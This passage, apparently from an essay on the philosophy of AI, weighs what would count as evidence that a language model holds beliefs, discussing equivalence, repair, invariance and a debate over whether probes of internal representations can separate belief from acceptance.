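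On the representational view, the main question is whether the same internal state produces both answers. Recognized equivalence is the strongest evidence that it does, because an agent that has connected two descriptions should be able to move from one to the other. Repair comes next, since it would show that the agent can use the representation in reasoning. Invariance in most answers is only indirect evidence, because the same representation can lead to different answers, as with the model that assigned a patient a 40% chance of disease and still refused the bet.

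Researchers can look for such representations directly, and some think they have found promising candidates. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein base their case on models' internal representations and dispositions to act. But according to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein consider it unclear whether models use these representations as people use beliefs. Friedman and Duede think probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes separately and see which changed the model's answers.
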